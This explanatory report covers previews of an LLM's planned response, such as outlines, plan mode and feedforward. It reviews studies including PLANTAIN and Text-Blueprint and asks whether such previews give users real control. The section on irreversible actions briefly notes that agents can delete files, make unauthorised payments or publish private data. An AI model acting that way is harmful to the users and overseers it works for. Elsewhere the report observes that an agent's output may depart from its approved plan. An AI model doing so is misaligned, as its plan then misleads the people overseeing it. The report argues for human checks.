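# Previews of an LLM's planned response and their effect on user control

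## What is a preview of an LLM's response?

A preview of a large language model's (LLM's) response shows the user the planned response before the model generates it in full. It may be a list of headings, a numbered set of steps or a few sample phrases. A preview is meant to let the user catch a problem with the plan before anyone spends time on a finished answer. Coding assistants, spreadsheet tools, slide generators and chatbots now offer some version of it.

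A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts with the user's request (the prompt) and computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same prompt can yield many different answers. Saying that a model "intends" an answer is shorthand, because no finished answer exists before the model writes it. The preview is also generated text, and the model usually uses it to predict the rest of the response.

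Many current models also produce working text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model's chain of thought included a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers, and its final answer was the coffee bean. Products often hide this text or show only a summary.

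An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, through extra software so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Besides writing text, it may edit a workbook or complete a purchase. "Execution" is the stage in which the model writes the answer or carries out the steps.

### An example: the parental-leave guide

Suppose someone in a personnel department asks for a short guide to the company's parental-leave policy for new staff. Before writing it, the system shows this outline:

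- Origins of parental-leave law
- Reforms since then
- Important court rulings
- What our company offers
- Further reading

Three of the outline's five headings are legal history, and none covers how to apply, which is probably what a new employee most needs. This difference between what the user wants and what the model plans to produce is called a mismatch. The user can steer the model by deleting the history and adding a heading, rewording the request, or interrupting. If the finished guide then follows the corrected outline closely, the preview had high fidelity.

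A list of topics like this one is an outline. If the system had instead listed the steps it proposed to take (open the policy document, extract the eligibility rules, write the guide, save it to the staff site), the preview would be a plan. Plan mode is a product setting in which an agent proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval before acting.

### What a preview is not

The system might have first asked whether the guide was for managers or new parents. A clarifying question like this shows the user what the system has left undecided, while a preview shows what it has already decided. Answering clarifying questions would not have prevented the three sections on legal history, because no sensible system would ask whether the user wants them.

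Previews and clarifying questions often come together. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a plan mode they built for Microsoft Excel and call clarifying questions a more implicit form of planning. Their agent asks its questions once. If the user leaves one unanswered, the model makes an assumption and shows it in the plan. In their example, a woman who wants a household budget skips a question about charts. When the plan arrives, she removes an irrelevant category for debt payments, then decides she does want a chart and asks for one in the chat.

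A reasoning trace, the visible form of the chain of thought, also appears before the answer, but it includes ideas the model later drops. The first half of the riddle-solver's trace included a pencil and a candle, neither of which was in the final answer. A user who objected to the pencil would have been correcting an idea the model was about to drop anyway.

A streamed answer appears on screen word by word, and the user can stop it partway. This works quite well for noticing some mismatches. The personnel officer, for example, knows that something is off after two paragraphs on the history of parental-leave law. Omissions are harder to notice, because the section on how to apply could always come next, and she can't be sure it is missing until the text ends. An outline lets her see the gap at once, if she looks for it.

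With a complete first draft the full output exists, and the user is reacting to a finished thing. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people tend to fixate on the first solution they see and polish it locally instead of looking for a better one further off. (An outline is a first proposal too, and nothing in that argument exempts it.)

These categories overlap, and more so in products. Kumar and colleagues let users run a plan up to a chosen step, such as step 4, and inspect the spreadsheet before continuing. The screen then shows both a partial draft and a preview of the rest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026), ChatGPT outlines its work at the start of longer answers, and the user can redirect it midway. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes this feature as both a preview and thinking out loud.

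Some previews come from an assistant's habits rather than from a designed feature. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, treats "planning visibility" as a behavioural trait: some assistants outline a plan before starting a complex task, and others start directly. Kumar and colleagues similarly observe that Claude for Excel may include a plan in its reply, but only at the agent's discretion. Users of such tools can't count on getting a preview.

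### Feedforward and feedback

Researchers in human-computer interaction were studying this sort of display well before LLMs. They call it feedforward, which means information about what an action will lead to, given before the user takes it. In Microsoft Office, for example, resting the mouse on a formatting option shows some changes in the document before the user commits to them. *Fortunettes* (Coppers, Luyten and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feedforward, which answers "what if?", from feedback, which comes after the action and answers "what happened?". The paper cites a 2002 paper by the designers Djajadiningrat, Overbeeke and Wensveen for the concept of feedforward.

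*OctoPocus* (Bau and Mackay, 2008) is an early example, designed for people who give commands by drawing shapes with a mouse or pen. Experts can use such gestures quickly, but beginners struggle because they can't see which shapes exist. In OctoPocus, a user who presses and hesitates for about a quarter of a second sees the available gestures fan out from the cursor as coloured paths, each labelled with its command. As she starts to trace "copy", the path for "paste" vanishes and the path for "cut" grows thinner. A path's thickness shows how much further she can stray before the software stops recognising that gesture. The remaining path is feedforward, its changing thickness is feedback, and both update continuously as she draws. In experiments, people worked significantly faster and learned arbitrary gestures better with OctoPocus than with a conventional help menu.

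Coppers and colleagues did something similar for ordinary buttons and checkboxes. If the user rests the mouse on "I agree to the terms", the checkbox shows that clicking will tick it, and the "Confirm registration" button shows that it will become available. They tested this online with 94 people, who had to complete five small tasks in as few clicks as possible. Average clicks per task fell from 6.5 to 4.0, but average time rose from 32 to 41 seconds. The only individual task with a statistically significant slowdown was car configuration, where the previews also saved no clicks. Even so, 71% of participants believed that the previews had made them quicker. These results don't carry over to outlines of an LLM's answer, but they are worth remembering when a study of an AI tool also finds that people take fewer steps, spend more time and believe they were faster.

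Coppers and colleagues state that software can only show the result of an action if that result is known beforehand. To preview the effect of a checkbox, their toolkit runs the code that would handle the real click and displays the outcome instead of applying it. If the code behaves the same way both times, the preview is guaranteed to be correct. An outline of an LLM's response has no such guarantee, because five lines leave nearly everything about the finished text open, and two runs from the same outline can differ. The preview the personnel officer sees is therefore closer to a forecast, or perhaps a promise, than to a computed result.

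Min and Xia (2025), in *Feedforward in Generative AI*, brought the older term "feedforward" to LLMs, defining it as telling users what the AI will generate before they submit the prompt. One of their prototypes shows an outline and a miniature map of the coming answer when the user pauses while typing. Plan mode doesn't fit this definition because the plan appears after the user submits the prompt. It does fit the general concept of feedforward if the relevant action is pressing the button that starts execution. This report uses "preview" for both cases.

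Min and Xia propose that such designs can vary in the form of the display, its level of detail, and how far users can manipulate it. Bau and Mackay had already included level of detail among their dimensions for gesture guides. Min and Xia offer the prototypes as design proposals to start a discussion, without a measured benefit. Work on feedforward also continues outside text. In *Foresee*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generate augmented-reality previews of physical and on-screen procedures, including what would happen if the user departed from the instructions. They tried the previews with 24 people on digital painting, gameplay and cocktail making.

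### The gulf of envisioning

Explanations of why users might need a preview of an answer they requested usually start with the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's account of interaction. In this account, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out the actions, performs them, and then perceives, interprets and judges the result. The process can leave a gulf of execution between what the user wants and the actions the system offers, and a gulf of evaluation between what the system displays and what the user can understand from it.

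Subramonyam and colleagues argue that LLMs narrow the first gulf, because plain language replaces menus and commands, and that the difficulty moves to an earlier stage which most interface research took for granted, the forming of the intention. They call the new distance the gulf of envisioning and divide it into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing what the task should be, in enough detail for the model to do it.
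- The instruction gap is not knowing how to put the request, when small changes of wording can change the result a good deal.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect back, and so having nothing to judge the output against.

In their example, the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" gets a generic speech. A better prompt would specify that Taylor is a best friend, the occasion is a retirement party, and the toast should last about five minutes, with a humorous twist and a line about golf. To write that prompt, the user has to do a fair part of the planning in her head first, which is tiring, so she will often type the short version.

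The personnel officer, too, may have left out "explain how to apply" because she has handled so many applications that she no longer thinks of it as something to explain. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example that people find it surprisingly hard to give full instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one as they talk. A preview helps most directly with the intentionality gap, since it gives her an idea of what to expect. It may also help with the capability gap if seeing a bad outline reminds her what a good one would contain.

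The gulf of envisioning is a conceptual argument based on cognitive science and an analysis of three existing interfaces, with no measurement of the gulf's size. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still includes it alongside Norman's two gulfs and describes users as consistently underspecifying their prompts, but the study it cites for that claim dates from 2023, and models have changed a lot since.

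### Seeing, editing and approving

Previews can give users quite different kinds of control. In the simplest version of the parental-leave example, the outline appears and the model immediately starts writing the guide. The officer can see the problem, but to fix it she has to interrupt or ask again afterwards. In another version, she can delete the three history headings and type "How to apply" into the list. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), the synthesis of a research workshop held that year, treats such editing as a form of prompting. That seems right, because she is instructing the model by changing its proposal. In a third version, the model doesn't start writing the guide until she clicks a button to approve the outline.

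Existing products combine these powers in different ways. Shape of AI's *Action plan*, an entry in a catalogue of interface designs, distinguishes "advisory" plans, which the user can see but need not review, from "contractual" ones, which block the work until the user confirms. It lists the slide generator Gamma as a tool that presents an outline and continues without waiting for confirmation. In coding tools, users may be able to approve a plan but not edit it directly. Kumar and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, most tools with a visible, lasting plan did not let users edit it in place, so users had to ask the agent to change a step.

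The distinction matters because each power could help or fail for different reasons. Seeing an outline doesn't help a user who doesn't read it. Editing might improve the result, or only make people feel more in charge. Required approval gives users time to think but delays the response, and their click looks like consent whether or not they thought about the plan. Approving the outline with the missing section is an example of overreliance, which means accepting a plan or output that is wrong, while rejecting a good outline is an example of underreliance.

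Experiments seldom test these separately. Kumar and colleagues' Excel prototype shows the plan in its own pane, lets users add, remove, reorder and rewrite steps, and leaves the workbook unchanged until they press "Execute Plan". It also asks clarifying questions and allows partial runs. Kumar and colleagues compared the whole prototype with an agent that starts work immediately, so any difference between the two can't be attributed to seeing the plan alone.

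## Why might seeing the plan first give users more control?

The case for previews depends on five premises. Any of them could fail, as the parental-leave guide shows:

| Premise | How it could fail for the guide | Later section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The preview shows how the model read the request. | "What our company offers" looks right, but the model is working from last year's policy. | How is a preview produced, and how does it steer the answer? |
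| The preview is quicker to check than the output. | The outline runs to two pages, so the personnel officer might as well read the guide. | When is a preview worth the time and attention it takes? |
| The user notices mismatches in it. | She sees five sensible headings and doesn't think of how to apply. | Do users examine a plan or simply accept it? |
| The user can correct them. | She sees the gap, but the only button is "Continue". | Do users correct misunderstandings earlier when they see a plan? |
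| The output follows the correction. | She adds "How to apply", and the model fills that section with one line telling staff to contact her. | Does the final answer match the preview? |

If any of these premises fails, the outline gives her no more control than waiting for the guide would have. Even modest losses at each step add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outline exposes 80% of misreadings, she notices 80% of those, she corrects 80% of the ones she notices, and the model follows 80% of her corrections. Only about 40% of misreadings get fixed. Studies of whether editing the plan improves the result test the last two premises together.

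Two separate arguments support checking early: misunderstandings are cheaper to fix while they are small, and some actions are irreversible.

### Checking understanding in small steps

People in conversation constantly check that the other person is following. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, based their account of this on a large collection of secretly taped British conversations. They argue that a speaker has finished asking a question only when speaker and listener share the belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, a standard called the "grounding criterion". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, point out that the speaker can't know whether the listener has understood unless the listener gives some evidence.

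Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, moving on to a relevant reply, saying "uh huh", showing what one has understood, for example by paraphrasing, and repeating the words exactly. Sometimes the reply is the first sign of a misunderstanding. In one taped conversation, a man asks who evaluates a property, and a woman names the building society's surveyor. He meant to ask who decides the asking price. He rephrases and she answers again, so the mistake takes two short turns to fix.

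Checking took little effort because the turns were short. In these conversations, listeners accepted a median of between 9 and 13 words at a time. Clark and Schaefer explain this as a compromise: checking every word would take too long, but misunderstandings can grow if people check too rarely. A chatbot that answers a one-line request with an 800-word guide goes through sixty or more such stretches without a check, and showing an outline first restores one near the start.

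Speakers present difficult material in smaller pieces. A woman giving a bank's address over the telephone breaks it into six pieces and waits for a response after each. When the listener says "sorry" after "nine to thirteen", she repeats only that piece.

An outline is closest to a paraphrase in this scheme. Exact repetition ranks higher when people talk to each other. But a program can copy a request back without doing anything else with it, so the user probably learns more from a list of what the answer will contain.

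Clark and Schaefer also argue that people try to keep the combined effort of speaker and listener low, and that careful wording at the start usually saves work later. A short prompt followed by a correction to the outline can therefore be a reasonable strategy, if the correction is quick. Min and Xia describe the alternative as trial and error, in which the user submits a prompt, reads the result, rewords the prompt and submits it again.

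Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025) apply this research to LLMs in *PLANTAIN*. They trained a model to show a step-by-step plan before it finished its hidden reasoning. A second LLM, standing in for the user, saw the request and the plan but not the reasoning, and it could reject a plan or choose among several. The first visible text arrived over 60% sooner, and the share of maths and coding problems solved at the first attempt improved by about 6%. The improvement in accuracy suggests that a plan can help show whether the model is on the right track, at least for problems with checkable answers. No people took part, so the study did not test whether they would spot the bad plans. Some of the gain may also come from the planning itself, since Liang and colleagues observe that reasoning from an explicit plan improves accuracy.

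### Checking before an irreversible action

Suppose the officer's agent will also email the finished guide to all staff. If she dislikes a guide in a chat window, she can ask for another, but she can't take back an email that 2,000 people have read. If she only checks the guide after it is sent, she can't prevent a mistake.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a person has to judge an agent's actions while it is working, because agents can delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data, and people who review only the outputs don't reliably catch the errors. The paper adds that testing before release can't cover every case, because developers build agents to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance.

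The case for stopping an agent before a consequential step differs somewhat from the case for previewing its plan. If a plan reads "extract the eligibility rules, write the guide, email it to all staff", a user can see that the agent will send an email. She can't see that it will misread a rule and promise staff six months' leave instead of three, because the agent hasn't made that mistake yet when she approves the plan. To catch it, she needs another check after the agent writes the guide and before it sends the email. Mitchell and colleagues include such checks among their remedies and call them "action gating", which means the agent needs explicit verification before it takes a consequential step. They also warn that even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

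The time it takes to check a preview matters less when an agent is about to act than when a model is writing a chat answer. A preview that takes as long to check as the draft itself is pointless if the worst outcome is a useless draft. But if an agent is about to email the whole company, a user may reasonably spend longer checking the plan than she would have spent reading the email.

### When users don't yet know what they want

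So far the officer has known what a good guide would contain, even if she forgot to say it. But people often don't know what they want until they see a result, so a plan forces them to make decisions too early.

*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko et al., 2011) surveys research on people who write programs for their own use, such as scientists analysing their data or office workers building spreadsheets. These people care about some goal other than the software and rarely want to write down requirements. They may discover the requirements only while building the program. Professional developers who use agile methods have the same problem, but they expect it and plan for it. Ko et al. add that most benefits of explicit design come in the long term and on a large scale, so someone making a small tool for herself may see little reason to design it explicitly.

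The people in that survey had to build their first result themselves. An LLM can now produce one in minutes. That strengthens the objection, because users may find it easier to look at a finished budget than to imagine one from a seven-step plan.

More recent work on AI tools describes the same behaviour. *DuetUI* (2025) presents a system in which users and an agent build task interfaces together. In its preliminary study, all 12 participants stated their goals in phases, starting with a basic aim that got them a first result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on AI-guided mathematical discovery, argues that users typically can't fully describe their objective before they start, and rely on experiments to define it.

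*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The formal tone of the first draft feels wrong, but she can't say why, and when the assistant asks what tone she would like, she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after it too distant. She realises only after several more turns that she wants an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. An outline wouldn't have helped much, since all these drafts could have had the same headings.

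Kim and colleagues designed simulated users who could ask only for things they had already discovered they wanted. When the researchers instructed a Llama model to help with discovery, it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model with the same instruction offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. These results partly reflect how the simulated users were designed, so they don't show how often real people have this limitation. But when Kim and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers do writing tasks, the workers were more satisfied and finished sooner with a model trained to help them discover what they wanted.

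Approving a plan could do some harm. The officer has no opinion about the "Further reading" heading, so she leaves it in, and once she approves the plan, the system follows it as if she had asked for that heading. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of how AI tools handle what users want, finds that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from committed intentions. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that working with an AI system can also change what counts as success. A designer who started out wanting a minimalist look may see some alternatives and decide that accessibility matters more, so the plan that was right when she made it would now produce the wrong design.

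Planning can still work if users can carry out part of a plan and then revise the rest. The officer could let the model write "What our company offers", see that it reads like a contract, and change the remaining headings before the model continues. This is much like dictating the bank's address one piece at a time. In the Excel study by Kumar and colleagues, 6 of 24 participants ran only part of a plan. Still, 7 said they liked the version without a plan because it made refining a result easier or quicker, and one said of it, "You can just change your mind on the fly."

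A preview can also contain a small sample of the result. Min and Xia propose showing example phrases as the user moves a slider from informal to formal. Such phrases might have suited the essay writer better than a list of headings.

Partial execution loses some of the time a preview was supposed to save, because the user again has to wait for output and read it. It also works only for steps she can reverse, so she couldn't test the plan by emailing the guide to half the staff.

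### Having control and feeling in control

A user has actual control if the output changes the way she wants when she intervenes. Actual control and the feeling of control can each occur without the other.

In the spreadsheet study, 14 of the 24 participants praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan's steps. Only 2 edited the plan in the plan pane, and the finished workbooks had similar features with and without plan mode. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar study of computational notebooks (documents that combine code with its results), in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that steering tools made people feel more in control but didn't affect their performance. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and argue that such tools are valuable even when nobody uses them.

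A participant who read a good plan and left it alone may have had all the control she needed, because she could have changed it. But people may also just like seeing a tidy list that they could edit. Counting features in the workbooks can't settle this, because two budgets with the same charts and categories may suit one person and not another. It would be better to know whether each person got the spreadsheet she wanted. When asked, 19 participants said the spreadsheet was what they were aiming for when they used plan mode, and 20 said so when they didn't.

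A study that measures only whether users feel in control could therefore pick up a placebo effect. Most people who tried the checkbox previews in *Fortunettes* believed the previews had made them quicker, although average time went up. False confidence can also do harm, because an officer who thinks she dealt with every problem at the outline stage has less reason to read the guide before it goes out. A study that measures only outputs would miss users who can steer the model well but don't realise it and go back to doing the work by hand.

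To measure both, researchers could ask people what they want, plant a known mismatch in the plan, check whether the final output contains the correction, and then ask how much in control they felt. They would also need to ask people again at the end what they want, because wishes can change. If the officer decides halfway through that she would rather have a one-page checklist, the researchers would otherwise count a guide that matches her original request as a success, even though she would consider it a failure.

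## How is a preview produced, and how does it steer the answer?

A preview steers an answer when the system puts the preview in the model's context, alongside the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written. It then affects every word that follows. Ordinary software around the model can also restrict its actions, for instance by withholding the tool that sends emails until the user approves a plan.

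A plan in the model's context makes some answers more likely without ruling any out. A restriction in the software can prevent an action entirely, since a model without an email tool can't send an email. In nearly all the designs below, the text of the preview influences the answer but doesn't restrict it.

Let x be the request, z the plan and y the answer. Without a plan, the model draws its answer from p(y | x), the probability of each possible answer given the request. A model that plans first draws a plan from p(z | x) and then an answer from p(y | x, z). If the personnel officer changes the plan from z to z′, the answer comes from p(y | x, z′) instead. When she adds "How to apply" to the outline of the parental-leave guide, a full section on applying becomes much more likely, but the model could still write only a single line under that heading telling staff to contact her.

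### Predicting the answer before the user sends the prompt

When the user pauses while typing, Min and Xia's chat prototype previews the answer in two displays. The first gives the key topic in a phrase, with an outline of the expected answer. The second is a "minimap", a column of blank blocks representing paragraphs, so the user can see whether the answer is likely to be too long or too short.

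The user can edit her prompt in response, which updates both displays. In one of Min and Xia's examples, a user wants a definition of Wizard of Oz prototyping, a research technique in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. As the outline changes, she may realise that the technique's advantages and limitations would be more useful to her than the definition.

She can also work directly on the displays by deleting a subtopic from the outline or a block from the minimap, or by dragging the edge of the minimap to see more detail. If she selects part of the outline, the system suggests changes, such as adding examples or turning the content into a bulleted list.

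If the user edits the prompt, the model writes the final answer from the new request. The effect of deleting a heading is less clear, because Min and Xia don't explain how the edited outline reaches the model when it writes the answer. If the system adds the outline to the prompt, the outline informs the answer. If it doesn't, the outline and the answer come from separate runs, and deleting a heading changes only the display.

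In that second case, even an unedited preview could mislead. For example, if the model reads an ambiguous request one way in 60% of runs and another way in 40% (invented figures), an outline and an answer produced in separate runs would follow different readings 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A system that shows an outline should therefore pass it to the model whether or not the user has edited it.

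Min and Xia's three design dimensions come from this prototype and three others:

- **Representation** is the form of the preview. For a system that generates small applications, a list of operations could show what kind of interface the user will get, while a rough sketch of the screen might show the layout better.
- **Level of detail** is how much of the answer the preview gives away. The outline names the subtopics, while the minimap leaves out the words altogether.
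- **Manipulability** is what the user can do with the preview. She might only be able to reword her prompt, or she might also be able to select, move and resize parts of the preview.

The other prototypes show why the right choice depends on the task. Someone who asks a shopping site for only linen-textured couches can't tell whether the system will add a filter, run a new search or build a new list, so Min and Xia show the operations it is about to perform. For an agent looking for basketball tickets, they mark the part of the web page the agent will read and add a second cursor where it will click next, which the user can drag somewhere else.

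The cursor's position specifies a click completely, so if the software clicks where the user left the cursor, her correction takes effect exactly. But an outline heading leaves most of its section for the model to fill in.

Min and Xia report no user study, so they can't say whether people would understand a minimap or stop typing long enough to read an outline.

### Writing the plan first and the text second

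The simplest way to connect a plan to an answer is to have one model write the plan and then the answer. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a system that finds web documents for a query and summarises them. Its plan, called a blueprint, is a list of questions with short answers. For the query "What is the Titanic known for?", the blueprint includes questions about what kind of ship the Titanic was and what it hit. The idea comes from a linguistic theory that each stretch of a text answers some question, so a list of questions can describe what a text will contain and in what order.

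Existing training data paired documents with summaries but had no blueprints, so Narayan and colleagues had earlier developed ways to add them. Huot and colleagues then trained a model, very small by today's standards, to produce both the blueprint and the summary. They built two versions that differ in when they plan.

In the first version, the model writes the whole blueprint and then the whole summary. In the second, it plans and writes one sentence at a time, using the documents and the sentences it has already written. The second version had a practical advantage because models of this kind handled long outputs poorly, and a full blueprint made the output longer.

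Planning sentence by sentence is poorly suited to previews, however, because the plan for the last sentence doesn't exist until the model has written all the others. The personnel officer could see what the next sentence of her guide would cover, but she would need the whole plan before the model started writing to see that the guide would never explain how to apply.

In the demonstration, users could switch items on and off in the whole-plan version, and a third version let them type their own questions. Huot and colleagues trained the third version on questions without answers, since users can't be expected to know the answers to their own questions.

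When a user removes an item, the system gives the model the shortened blueprint as though the model had just written it, and the model continues with a new summary (the step from z to z′ described above). Huot and colleagues give the example "Why is the sky blue?", for which the first item in the blueprint was wrong. A simple automatic check would probably have missed the error, because the item read fluently and its answer appeared in the source documents. After the item was removed, the new summary no longer contained the mistake. Users could also keep only the items about blue skies for a short summary, or add those about sunsets for a longer one.

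The demonstration shows the first blueprint together with the first summary, so the user must wait for a full output before she can edit anything. The blueprint is therefore a preview only of the second summary.

Most of the evidence that such edits help comes from automatic edits. Huot and colleagues cite a test in which Narayan and colleagues automatically deleted every item whose answer was missing from the source documents, which made the resulting summaries more faithful to those documents. Huot and colleagues expected people to do better than this filter, but left measuring human edits to future work.

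Current chatbots can do the same thing without special training. A product can ask the model for an outline, show it to the user, and put the corrected version in the next request. If the officer edits the outline directly, the system can replace the old version with hers. If she instead types "drop the history" into the chat, the context contains the old outline, her objection and perhaps a revised outline, so the history headings can still influence what the model writes.

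### Training a model to show its plan early

If a reasoning model shows its plan only after a long hidden chain of thought, the plan saves the user little waiting. PLANTAIN, a system by Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Southern California, shows the plan earlier. The model produces a short hidden thought, a visible plan, more hidden thought and then the visible answer.

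Instructing a model to plan first didn't work reliably. In preliminary experiments, models often put the plan inside the hidden reasoning and went back to thinking first and then answering. Liang and colleagues therefore trained two small open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to plan first.

They first had a larger model write sample responses in the new format. For a programming task, a sample might contain a thought, an outline of the solution, another thought, the code, a third thought, and some unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code. They kept the thoughts short by cutting each one off after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they fine-tuned the small models, training them further to imitate these samples.

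The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score for a programming task was:

reward = format × (1 + correctness + helpfulness + unit tests)

- **Format** is 1 if the response has all the required parts in the right order, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Correctness** is the share of a set of reference tests that the code passes.
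- **Helpfulness** is a score from 0 to 1 that another LLM gives the outline.
- **Unit tests** is 1 if the response includes tests, and 0 if it doesn't.

A response in the right format that passes 60% of the tests, gets 0.5 for its outline and includes unit tests scores 1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 1) = 3.1. The format term multiplies everything else, so a response with perfect code but no outline scores 0. This makes the model show a plan every time.

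The formula has no term for whether the code follows the outline, so a helpful outline followed by correct code of a different design would receive the full reward. This kind of training rewards good plans and good answers separately. If the answer follows the plan, it does so because the plan is in the model's context when it writes the answer.

#### Choosing or rejecting a plan

After training, Liang and colleagues tested two ways of using the plan. In Best-of-N, the model writes several different plans at once (five in the reported results), a judge picks the best, and the model continues from that one. In Rewind-and-Repeat, the model writes one plan and the judge accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the system returns to the original request, adds the rejected plan to a list of failures, and has the model write a different one. If the judge rejects every attempt, the system picks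 one of the rejected plans at random and continues from it.

Neither method edits a plan. Picking a plan determines which z is in the context, and rejecting one adds an example of what to avoid. The judge cannot intervene once the model starts answering, so its decision informs the answer, but the model can still depart from it.

The table gives the percentage of problems for which the 8-billion-parameter model's first full answer was correct. Rewind-and-Repeat may go through several plans before producing that answer.

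| Benchmark | Think, then answer | Plan first, no judge | Best of five plans | Rewind-and-Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.0 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 54.5 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| BirdSQL (database queries) | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 70.6 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 59.0 | 61.6 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

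#### What the headline figures mean

Liang and colleagues claim an improvement of about 6% in their abstract, which they repeated for their 2026 poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, but 2–3% in the paper's conclusion. In the table's averages, Rewind-and-Repeat beat the ordinary model by 5.8 percentage points, which is the abstract's 6%. Planning without a judge contributed 2.6 points and the judge contributed 3.2, so the conclusion's 2–3% fits either part alone. The smaller model gained 4.9 points in total.

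The figures for waiting time also measure different things. Liang and colleagues counted hidden tokens before the first visible text, as a stand-in for seconds. For the larger model, the average fell from 1,538 to 520 when it planned first. This 66% cut matches the "over 60%" in the abstract. The sevenfold reduction claimed in the conclusion comes from a comparison with a judge that reads complete answers to the maths problems and sends the model back to the start after each rejection.

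In both comparisons, the plan arrives sooner. Liang and colleagues describe the total number of tokens as comparable, so a user who only wants the finished answer probably waits about as long as before.

Judging complete answers averaged 63.6%, slightly less than the 64.8% for judging plans. A short plan was therefore about as useful to the judge as a finished answer, which supports the premise that a preview can be quicker to check than the output. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Liang and colleagues report running the answer-judging version on the original model, without the extra training.

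The accuracy gains in the table are less impressive because planning helped in good part by keeping the reasoning short. The runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and many of those without a visible plan reached it before finishing. When Liang and colleagues doubled the limit, the ordinary model rose from 59.0% to 63.5% and Rewind-and-Repeat only from 64.8% to 65.4%, which cut Rewind-and-Repeat's lead from 5.8 points to 1.9.

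The training and test data also overlap. Liang and colleagues describe the training as limited to coding, but their appendix lists problems from MATH500 and MBPP in the training data, and they tested on all 500 MATH500 problems. The scores on those two benchmarks may therefore be too high. The overlap doesn't affect the database queries and the reading questions, where the gains at the original limit were 6.0 and 7.6 points.

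#### A judge in place of the user

The LLM that stood in for the user was instructed to approve plans that were complete, feasible, clear and consistent with the user's apparent intent. It rejected about a fifth of the first plans, approved around 60% of the first replacements, and approved about another 20% on the next try.

One reported result is hard to reconcile with the others. On database queries, the model solved 85% of the problems for which the judge had rejected the first plan, but at most 34% of all the database problems. Taken at face value, this means the problems with rejected first plans were much easier than the others. The 85% may well measure something different from the other figures.

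The judge knew nothing about the user's wishes beyond the written request. If the personnel officer's request didn't mention application instructions, the judge could only guess that she wanted them, while she would know as soon as she thought of them. PLANTAIN therefore tests whether a plan exposes errors in a model's approach to a well-specified problem, not whether it exposes a misunderstanding of what somebody wants. Liang and colleagues name studies with people and tests on ambiguous requests as the next steps.

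An example in their appendix shows how a plan can carry an error into the answer. The task is to write a database query that finds which customer in a certain group consumed the least in 2012. The second step of the plan links the table of monthly consumption to a table of gas stations by station number, but the consumption table has no station numbers, only customers, dates and amounts. The finished query is wrong because it follows the plan closely and makes the same impossible link. The step looks reasonable, so a user would have had to compare the plan with the database to notice the error.

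### Redirecting a model while it works

All the designs so far leave room for a decision before the model writes the final answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2026, instead outlined its work on longer answers in a "preamble" and continued without pausing. A user who wanted to add instructions or change its direction had to do so while it was working. OpenAI compared this to Codex, its coding agent, which already outlined its approach when it started a task.

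Before the preamble, ChatGPT users could already interrupt some slow answers. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button that let users add information without starting over in GPT-5 Pro and Deep Research, which can take minutes to respond. The preamble added an early statement of the approach, which gave users something specific to correct.

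OpenAI doesn't explain what happens technically when a user redirects the model. Most likely, the user's message is added to the context and the model continues from there, with the preamble and any work based on it still present. If so, the correction informs the rest of the answer, and its effect depends on when the user sends it. If the officer objects to the legal history within a few seconds, the model avoids most of that work, but if she reads the preamble slowly or looks at another window for a minute, it may have finished the history by then.

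Later, in July 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks such as research reports and presentations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users can still change its direction partway through a task, as well as follow its progress, answer its questions and approve important actions.

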